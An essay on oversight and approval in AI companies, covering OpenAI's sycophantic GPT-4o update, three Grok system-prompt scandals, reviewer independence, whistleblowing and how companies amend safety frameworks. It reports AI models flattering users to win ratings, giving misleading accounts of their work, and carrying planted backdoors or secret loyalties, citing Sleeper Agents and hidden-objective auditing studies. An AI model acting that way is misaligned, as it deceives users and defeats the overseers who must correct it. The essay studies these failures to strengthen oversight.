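OpenAI's sycophantic GPT‑4o update of April 2025 combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Employees had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT‑4o for some time, and researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot.

None of this work had produced a launch test. The expert testers who had doubts did not identify the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

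OpenAI has called the decision to launch a mistake, but the mistake was probably harder to see at the time. Someone would have had to hold back an update that users seemed to want because a few colleagues disliked the model's manner.

However, the user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. It counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also supplied the update's new reward signal. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well in such a trial because of the flattery, so the trial could not detect this fault. The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on a score or on pleasing users.

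OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was indirect or subjective and the user trial had gone well. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first. It would announce every update to ChatGPT's models, including subtle ones, and explain their known limitations. It had not announced the April update because it expected few people to notice the difference.

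The first of these promises is the most useful, because a tester no longer needs a number to justify an objection. But OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object or who decides whether their concern is serious enough. OpenAI abandoned GPT‑6.1 Astra because the model gave misleading accounts of its own work, which suggests that behaviour can now block a launch, though Astra was a new model and not an update.

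OpenAI also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". If OpenAI took this literally, it could not treat any update as routine, and staff would have so many to review that they might examine each one less carefully.

### Three changes to Grok

xAI's Grok answers questions on X, Elon Musk's social network, where anyone can read its replies. Between February and July 2025, three changes to its instructions caused public scandals.

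In February, users discovered that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI removed the line once people pointed it out. Babuschkin said Musk had not been involved and that the system was working as it should, since users could see the prompt.

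That description is generous. Users caught the change after it had taken effect, and it was easy to catch because it named the company's owner. Babuschkin also said that the employee, who had come from OpenAI, had not fully absorbed xAI's culture. The more important problem is that one person could change the instructions for every user.

At about 3.15 a.m. on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began to mention claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI acknowledged that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. The company did not identify the person or explain how they had done it. It is unclear whether xAI already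 had this process in February or introduced it afterwards.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change and promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It would also have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

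Publication soon revealed approved instructions too. Newsday reported that one was for Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media".

The third scandal followed in July. Over the 4 July holiday weekend, xAI updated the published prompt to tell Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. At about 11 pm on 7 July, an engineering update went live. The next day Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler".

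xAI blamed the engineering update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces its explanation that a change to code elsewhere in the system had brought old, discarded instructions back into use. xAI's staff removed or altered parts of the instructions and ran experiments to see which lines were responsible. They blamed one that told Grok not to fear offending politically correct people, one that told it to match the tone of a post, and one that told it to reply like a human and be engaging. When a post was hateful, Grok followed its lead. xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system and published a new prompt.

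The May remedies did not prevent this. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that the line about offending people was missing from the history of Grok's published prompts, so nobody outside xAI could have seen it and objected. xAI was publishing its prompts by hand, and Willison suggested publishing each one automatically when it went into use. The monitoring team may have helped, but Grok probably kept posting for several hours after staff saw the problem. xAI says it noticed bad answers on the morning of 8 July and that the update was live for 16 hours, which puts the shutdown in mid-afternoon.

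xAI did not say in this explanation whether anyone had reviewed the engineering update. Even if someone had, they might have seen only a change to some code, with no sign that it would alter Grok's instructions. A review of system prompts is incomplete unless it covers the whole text that reaches the model, including anything other software adds.

The approved instruction about political incorrectness may also have contributed. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, xAI withdrew that instruction after the scandal and restored it on 15 July. The New York Times tested old versions of Grok's prompt on the same 41 political questions and found that, by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of them. Some changes followed Musk's public complaints about Grok. A version sold to businesses without these instructions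 gave more neutral answers, which is good evidence that the prompts caused the shift.

Approval can stop an employee from changing a model against the company's wishes, but it can't stop a change the company wants. The unauthorised edits to Grok in February and May were short-lived. The deliberate edits affected Grok's answers more broadly, and no approval procedure controlled by xAI's leadership would have prevented them.

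Publication still worked in simpler cases. In mid-July xAI found that Grok 4, a newer model, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions when a user asked for its own. Willison (2025) reports that xAI added an instruction to the system prompt to rely on independent analysis and shared the edit on GitHub. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), published that November, Anthropic is the only other company compared that publishes its prompts, though only for its own apps and not for the service that software developers use. OpenAI, Google and Meta published none for their frontier models.

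### Software that refuses unapproved changes

A company can make its review process harder to bypass by having software check for approval. *Binary Authorization for Borg* (2019), a Google white paper, describes such a check on Borg, the system that runs most of Google's programs by assigning work to machines in its data centres.

When an engineer at Google changes code, a second engineer reviews the change before it enters the central code repository. A trusted build system turns the code into a program and records which source it came from. When someone tries to run the program, Borg, Google's system for running programs across its servers, checks that record against the service's rules. Depending on how strict the rules are, Borg can refuse to run a program built from unreviewed code, or run it and report the violation. The same control can cover configuration files, where a system prompt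 might be kept. An engineer can override the control in an emergency, but this leaves a record for others to examine.

Software that requires a second person's approval would probably have stopped Grok's February and May changes, if xAI had treated the prompt as something that needed review and the employee could not use the emergency override. It might not have stopped the July change, if a colleague had approved the code without understanding its effect. It would not have stopped the GPT‑4o update, which had all the approvals OpenAI required. The software can confirm that a second person agreed, but not that they read the change carefully or asked the right questions.

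Some AI companies require more than one person to authorise access to model weights, so that anyone trying to steal them would need an accomplice or a careless colleague. OpenAI lists multi-party approval among its controls on access to unreleased weights, along with encryption, detailed logs and continuous monitoring. Anthropic introduced two-party authorisation for access to weights in 2025 as part of its ASL-3 safeguards. Typically, an employee requests access for a stated purpose, a colleague approves, and the system grants access for a limited time.

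Carelessness may be the bigger weakness. Suppose reviewers approve one request in 20 without reading it. Someone who submits 14 harmful requests then has about a 51 per cent chance of getting at least one approved unread. The others may attract attention, but if each looks like an honest mistake, the reviewers may just send it back for correction.

### An insider who alters a model's loyalties

The person who changed Grok's prompt in May caused effects that anyone could see within hours. A more careful insider could train a model to behave normally for almost everyone while secretly serving one person or group. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call this a secret loyalty. They worry that a senior official or executive could use such models to seize power, especially once armies and governments depend on them. A secretly loyal model that helps develop its successors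 might also pass the loyalty on to them.

Experimental evidence suggests that hidden behaviour trained into a model can survive later safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, including reinforcement learning and training against examples of the model's own bad behaviour. The hidden behaviour persisted, most strongly in the largest models. In some cases the safety training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, as an insider tampering with a model would, so the experiment does not show how often it would arise by accident.

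A reviewer who doesn't know the trigger has little chance of finding it by asking questions. Even a six-digit code has a million possible values, and the trigger could equally be a name, a date or a subject. Access to the weights and training data helps. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the aim. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. All four teams had an advantage over most reviewers, because they had been asked to look for something suspicious.

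Controlling the training is safer than relying on examining the finished model. The company can require a second person to approve training data, reward signals and the code for each run, and can keep a record that links every released model to all of them. Two-party approval for access to weights is not enough, because an insider can alter the training data without touching the weights, and the training software will then change the weights using its normal access.

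These measures work best against an ordinary employee acting alone, and are much less effective against an executive who can choose the second approver, dismiss people who object or order an exception.

### Does approval prevent failures?

The best-known evidence on whether approval improves ordinary software comes from DORA, a research programme that surveys software teams. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim used four years of surveys, with more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations. They compared teams that needed an outside body, such as a manager or a change board, to approve every change with teams that needed this only for high-risk changes, relied on colleagues' review or had no approval process.

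In the surveys, teams reported how often they released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of their changes caused problems. Teams that needed outside approval released changes less often and more slowly, and took longer to recover. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. Forsgren, Humble and Kim concluded that outside approval was worse than having no approval process, and recommended review by colleagues, supported by automated tests.

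DORA's 2019 report, based on nearly 1,000 responses, found a similar pattern. Organisations with heavy formal approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group, and the report found no evidence that their changes failed less often. Slow approval may add risk, because teams that wait weeks for a meeting tend to release many changes at once, which makes a fault harder to trace. The GPT‑4o update illustrates that difficulty, though OpenAI combined its changes for other reasons.

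These studies have serious limits. The teams reported their own results. The researchers recruited many of the teams by asking participants to pass the survey on, so the sample may not represent software teams in general. The surveys show a correlation, which doesn't establish that approval causes poor results. A bank may set up a board because it has had several bad failures, and a team running a fragile old system may need both more approval and more time. The surveys also counted failures without giving extra weight to catastrophic ones. A board that prevented one disaster in 10,000 changes would hardly affect the failure rate, but it might be well worth the delay.

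Also, a change board for ordinary software mainly considers whether a change will break the system, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group must consider whether a model that works exactly as planned could help someone kill thousands of people. The DORA findings are a good reason not to send every system prompt edit to senior managers, but they provide little evidence about whether those managers should approve a dangerous new capability.

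A rare failure can be expensive, as it was for Knight Capital, an American trading firm. According to a 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, Knight was installing new trading software on eight servers in late July 2012 when a technician forgot to copy it to one of them. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

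The forgotten server still held an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a signal that had once switched this function on. When the market opened on 1 August, the signal switched the function on again, and it began sending orders without recording that they had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million and needed a rescue from outside investors within days.

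Knight's plan was reasonable and the mistake was in carrying it out, so a board of senior managers would probably not have helped. A colleague with a checklist, or software that compared all eight servers with the approved version, could have found the missing copy in a few minutes. This fits DORA's recommendation of review by colleagues and automated checks. Knight's failure also resembles Grok's in July, since in both cases the company had left discarded material in a live system and an unrelated change brought it back.

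Knight's attempt to reverse the change made the problem worse. Without knowing the cause, its staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, and the old function then started on those servers too. Returning to the previous version is normally the safest response to a bad update, but it is another change to a running system, and a company that has never rehearsed it may discover faults in the process during an emergency.

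## Whom the reviewers answer to

A reviewer is independent only to the extent that the people whose work they review cannot appoint them, set their pay or remove them. A reviewer who depends on those people can still object to a release, but takes a personal risk each time, and managers who dislike objections can gradually replace whoever makes them. This can happen without bad faith, because a chief executive choosing a safety adviser will want someone with good judgement, and most people think better of the judgement of those who agree with them.

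Safety staff depend on their company for research resources as well as salaries, so the company can limit what they find out without overruling them. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to Superalignment, a team studying how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount and that leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month, after both of its leaders had resigned.

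### Advisers whom management appoints

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew. OpenAI presents this as a way to bring in fresh perspectives without losing experience, but short terms also let leadership drop a difficult member without dismissing them or giving a reason. The choice of chair matters most, because the chair decides what the group recommends. The members are leaders at OpenAI, so they also have other jobs there and presumably own shares in the company.

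These terms would be normal for any other group advising a chief executive. In the three lines model, the SAG belongs to the second line, which works for management. The terms become a problem when outsiders treat the SAG's recommendation as an independent check.

In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety organisation closer to research. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety, left the company, and Saachi Jain replaced him, at first temporarily. According to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, the safety department now answers to Mia Glaese, whose role OpenAI expanded to vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions.

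The following month, a dispute arose over whether OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, shortly after the attack on Hugging Face, and had divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. The company reportedly called this streamlining ahead of a public share sale. OpenAI told Constantin (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that it had not disbanded the team, and that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

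In both accounts, senior staff are responsible for separate subjects, and nobody seems to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether these people still form a team, which matters because some dangers cross subjects. An agent that is good at hacking is more dangerous if it can also work alone for days, and specialists who each study one capability might overlook the combination. According to OpenAI, Jain can consider such capabilities together, though she also runs the rest of the safety department. Yeniçağ had reported in July that OpenAI was keeping the separate post of head of preparedness, but it is unclear what became of that post.

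The new reporting line may also weaken a safeguard that OpenAI announced in September. Its training guidelines allow the head of safety and the head or vice-president of research to each veto a run. If Glaese is the vice-president in question, Jain, as head of safety, could still veto a run that Glaese wanted, but she would be going against her own manager.

### The committee above management

The members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) come from the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and management does not appoint them. When OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, Sam Altman was a member and so helped to oversee his own decisions. He left that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists the members as Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who became chair;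 Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns.

The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. OpenAI had first proposed a nonprofit that was entirely separate from the business and, as Not For Private Gain points out, had no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, negotiated a different arrangement in return for not objecting.

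Under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee remains part of the nonprofit and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

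OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company and the nonprofit to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, whereas the Preparedness Framework says only that the committee can review decisions. An approval right would normally mean that the company must wait for the committee's approval, but the phrase could also describe a power to object in time. The contract would presumably settle which is meant, and OpenAI must give the attorney general a copy.

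The committee still depends on the company for much of what it knows. Company leaders brief it on the safety tests for major releases, and it also hears from the safety and security teams, who now work under the vice-president of research and safety. Under the California agreement, the nonprofit can ask for the company's models, research and employees free of charge when it reasonably needs them, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. That could help the committee investigate a model itself. However, any engineers it borrowed would later return to the managers whose work they had examined.

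The nonprofit also has money at stake. According to KPBS (2025), the restructuring gave it about 26 per cent of OpenAI, worth $130 billion. If halting a model reduced the company's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose $13 billion on paper. The directors do not own that money and their duty is to the mission, but the loss would leave the Foundation with less to spend on good causes. OpenAI did not respond when journalists asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

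Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, so they were largely supervising themselves. The agreements gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who served only on its own board. It appears to have met this condition in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He joined the SSC and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote.

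A company that wanted a compliant committee would be unlikely to choose Christiano. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he estimated a 15 per cent risk within three years that rapid progress in AI would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also asked outsiders to judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify. The committee's record is hard to assess by that standard, because OpenAI has not publicly attributed any of its stopped releases to the committee.

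### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, sits outside the board. It began in 2023 with five trustees, including Christiano, who left the following year to work for the government. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Their main power is to elect directors, eventually a majority of the board. They can therefore influence who supervises the chief executive, but they do not approve each model.

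The Trust used this power slowly and had appointed one director by mid-2024. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time that year that directors chosen by the Trust still owed duties to the company's stockholders, which could make it difficult for them to take drastic steps such as dismissing the chief executive on safety grounds. A public benefit corporation's directors may weigh the public interest against profit, so they would probably have some legal room to do this. But Anthropic's directors have no rule like OpenAI's that excludes shareholders' financial interests from safety decisions. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

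Anthropic added to those powers in April 2026, when it let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly. The power to approve reviewers is probably the most useful of these, because a company that chooses its own reviewers can pick lenient ones. But the trustees can only accept or reject the company's candidates, and Anthropic still prepares the briefings.

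### When a board dismissed the chief executive

OpenAI's board used its strongest formal power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. As directors of a nonprofit, they did not need investors' approval, and their decision took effect at once.

The dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Many of them admired Altman, but they also had money at stake, since OpenAI was planning a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors had given only a brief explanation, so employees who might have supported them had little basis for doing so. On the night of 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Helen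 Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, left the board.

Ilya Sutskever, another of the four, had secretly prepared a memo setting out the case against Altman. He later testified that he had considered proposing the dismissal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He sent the memo only to the independent directors because he feared that Altman would otherwise make the problem disappear. Days after voting for the dismissal, he signed the employees' letter demanding that the board reverse it.

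The law firm that investigated the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The board therefore had the legal power to dismiss him, but the dismissal failed because the company could not function without its employees, who could take jobs elsewhere. The episode also prompted OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

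Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but its failure supports his point. Halting one model would be much easier, because employees would lose a launch and perhaps some of the value of their shares, but not the leader they had chosen to work for. The SSC could also point to a specific danger, if it was willing to explain its decision. The failed dismissal is therefore only moderate evidence that the SSC could not stop a release, though it is strong evidence that a board needs support inside the company before it acts.

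### How far an engineer can take a concern

Most concerns start with staff well below the board. Suppose an engineer on the OpenAI team that noticed test agents on the internet in May 2026 had wanted the test to stop. The quickest way would have been to ask a manager. This works well if the manager agrees and has the authority to stop the test, but a manager who needs the test results has a reason to wait.

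The engineer could then have used OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, which covers suspected violations of the Preparedness Framework and problems with how staff carry it out. OpenAI promises to track and investigate reports, and has an anonymous hotline. Anonymity gives limited protection in a case like this, because if only six people had seen the traffic, anyone reading the report could tell that one of them wrote it.

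At Anthropic, an employee can anonymously report a suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. That officer also helps decide whether Anthropic's models are safe enough, so a report about a bad decision could reach one of the people who made it. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it committed to providing a way to take complaints about the officer's conduct to the board. In February 2026 it added more channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation, so they can raise early doubts without making an accusation.

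Employees can also write to directors, although this may carry risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said that he received a formal warning after sharing a memo about poor security with members of the board, and that the company cited the warning when it dismissed him in April 2024. OpenAI said that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but hearing his may have made other employees more reluctant to write to the board.

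If the company does not respond, an employee can go to a public authority. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, forbids developers to punish certain employees who report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague empowered to investigate. The employee must reasonably believe either that the developer has broken the law's requirements or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An employee who is punished for reporting can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

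The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell their officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company must keep it from that person. The quarterly rule helps concerns reach officers and directors even when managers would rather ignore them. But a quarterly report would come too late to stop an attack that unfolds over a weekend.

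SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the security team would probably qualify, but an engineer who noticed the strange traffic in May by chance might not. That traffic would also have been weak grounds for predicting 50 deaths, so the engineer might have had to argue that OpenAI was breaking its own published safety framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to follow. An older California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking, but much of what worries safety staff is legal.

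SB 53 does not specifically protect employees who speak to journalists or outside researchers. An employee might naturally take a concern to one of the four organisations that OpenAI appointed as embedded assessors in November 2026. But Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* describes a rule for one of them, Apollo Research. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but that helps little if an employee wants the first conversation to be private.

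Most of the public evidence about these channels comes from people who went around them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts. The next month, The Washington Post reported on a complaint to the US financial regulator alleging that OpenAI's agreements unlawfully discouraged employees from reporting to the authorities. OpenAI had also asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later described the GPT‑4 tests in India, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox reported them, and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

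Use of the internal channels is harder to measure. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several lapses in following its policy, including tests completed three days late and others that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It found these in its own review, and did not say that any employee had reported them. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised figures on the reports that protected employees make. A low figure could mean either that there were few problems or that employees were afraid to report them.

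The same official can sue, and on 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, brought a case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he blamed on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his claim that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified. No court has tested the allegations yet, and it is unclear whether any employee's report contributed to them. But an engineer who goes to the attorney general now would be talking to someone already looking into the company.

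### Auditors, and safety staff among researchers

An internal audit team could give employees a way to reach the board without going through their managers. Jonas Schuett, who earlier applied the three lines model to AI companies, argued for such a team in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The auditors would usually report to the board's audit committee. They would check whether the company's ways of finding and reducing risk worked and tell the directors what they found, but would not decide whether a model was safe. They would also receive reports from whistleblowers.

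After the July attack, for instance, auditors could have compared the warnings in the security team's records with what the SSC heard. Before the attack, they might have asked who could stop a cyber evaluation and found that nobody had a clear answer. Most of this work depends more on persistence and access to records than on expertise in machine learning. OpenAI's agreement with California requires the company to have an audit and risk committee made up of independent directors, and a team of auditors could report to it. The agreement does not mention creating such a team.

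Schuett also warned that audits slow work down, that senior managers can win the auditors over, and that auditors can find only the faults they know how to recognise. The last problem is serious for AI, because few people can tell a good test of deception from a poor one, and most of those who can already work in the laboratories. Auditors may end up checking that staff completed every form, and the board would learn little about the model.

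The best argument for Chen's arrangement at OpenAI is that a safety researcher who sits with the people training a model sees failed experiments that never reach a report, and can suggest a different reward signal before anyone has spent months on the wrong one. At launch, the same objection would take far more work to address and meet far more resistance. But a researcher who helped choose the training method will find it harder to judge the result, and if the research manager also decides promotions, objecting puts the researcher's own promotion at risk.

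A company could place safety researchers in research teams and still have someone outside research hire them, appraise them and set their pay. It could also keep a small audit team that answers to the board and checks whether anyone has acted on what the embedded researchers know. OpenAI has moved its safety staff closer to research, but it put a research executive in charge of them, so their appraisals seem to have moved into research too.

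### Challenger and the 737 MAX

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in the boosters, and the engineers did not want to fly below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch until then. NASA managers disputed their evidence during a conference call. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the advice over the engineers' objections. A seal failed the next day, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

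The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that Thiokol had reversed its advice "in order to accommodate a major customer". The senior NASA officials who made the final decision did not know that the engineers had objected. At two of NASA's centres, the safety offices reported to the organisations whose work they were supposed to check. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call. The commission recommended a safety office reporting directly to the head of NASA. After a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up in 2003, investigators found that NASA's safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money.

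The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), put less weight on pressure from above. She argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept damaged seals as normal because earlier flights had survived, and that the managers largely followed their own rules. The engineers' evidence was also incomplete, since seals had been damaged on a warm day too. Independence protects a person who has noticed a danger, but it does little when most people in the organisation have stopped noticing it. If Vaughan is right, a more independent reviewer might also have agreed to the launch.

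The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, let Boeing employees act as its representatives and carry out part of the certification of the 737 MAX. From 2009, Boeing selected these representatives as well as paying them. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that 39 per cent of those who answered an internal Boeing survey in 2016 had perceived potential undue pressure, and that 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

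Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. According to a House committee, Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result, although some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of it. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress then required the FAA to approve each of these representatives and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work.

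The comparison with AI companies holds best for the reviewers' position. SAG members, like Boeing's representatives, work for the company whose product they assess, and OpenAI's leadership has more freedom to choose them than Boeing now has to choose its representatives. The Challenger engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe, when NASA should have required proof that it was safe. OpenAI's security responders faced a similar burden in June 2026, when they could find no requirement to stop the cyber evaluation. In both cases, people who might have acted on a warning did not receive it or did not understand it.

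The comparison is weaker on authority. Boeing's representatives exercised powers that belonged to the FAA, and could in principle have taken a problem to it as part of their job. The Safety Advisory Group's authority comes entirely from OpenAI, so a member who loses an argument with the chief executive has no regulator to back them. AI companies do have one advantage over NASA, which could not recall Challenger after lift-off. They can withdraw most models within hours, though that is little help if the harm comes quickly.

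Aerospace engineers also have better evidence to argue with than AI reviewers do. Thiokol's staff could name a part, a temperature and a way for the part to fail, and still lost the argument. The OpenAI testers who felt in April 2025 that a model seemed slightly off could name nothing so specific. A reviewer with such a vague doubt needs more protection than an engineer with a measurement, because a manager can much more easily dismiss the doubt as a matter of taste.

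## How companies change their own approval rules

If an approval rule gets in a company's way, the company can break the rule or change it. Changing it is usually safer, because breaking it can lead to a lawsuit or a scandal. An approval rule therefore does little to constrain a company if it is easy to amend. For example, if the people who want to release a model can also raise the threshold that would block it, the rule delays them only for as long as the amendment takes.

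### OpenAI's two amendment procedures

OpenAI amends its two frameworks in different ways. For the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for regulators, it lists who may propose changes: the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates the document needs. OpenAI must present material changes "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI must also publish those changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update.

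The procedure is headed "Update and approval process" but does not specify who approves an update. "For oversight" could mean that the SSC and the Irish board must agree to a change, or only that they are told about it. The SSC's approval right under OpenAI's agreement with California might settle the question, if amending a framework counts as an action on safety and security. The 30 days start when the change is made, so OpenAI could relax a requirement, release a model under the new wording the next day and explain the change four weeks later.

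OpenAI also assesses this framework at least once a year. If it finds that it has not followed its European commitments, it must draw up and carry out a plan to correct this, and update the framework "as appropriate". Under that wording, OpenAI could respond to breaking a rule partly by changing the rule.

The Preparedness Framework is easier to amend. The SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides, just as for a release. In effect, the chief executive can rewrite the conditions for their own release decisions, although the board can reverse the decision afterwards. OpenAI promises to review the document at least once a year, but sets no deadline for publishing changes and does not require anyone to show them to the SSC first.

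The stricter procedure also has a gap. The Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a deployment, so OpenAI could change those details in the appendix without amending the Frontier Governance Framework, whose changes it has promised to publish. Neither document says that the appendix is part of both frameworks, though a regulator might argue that it is.

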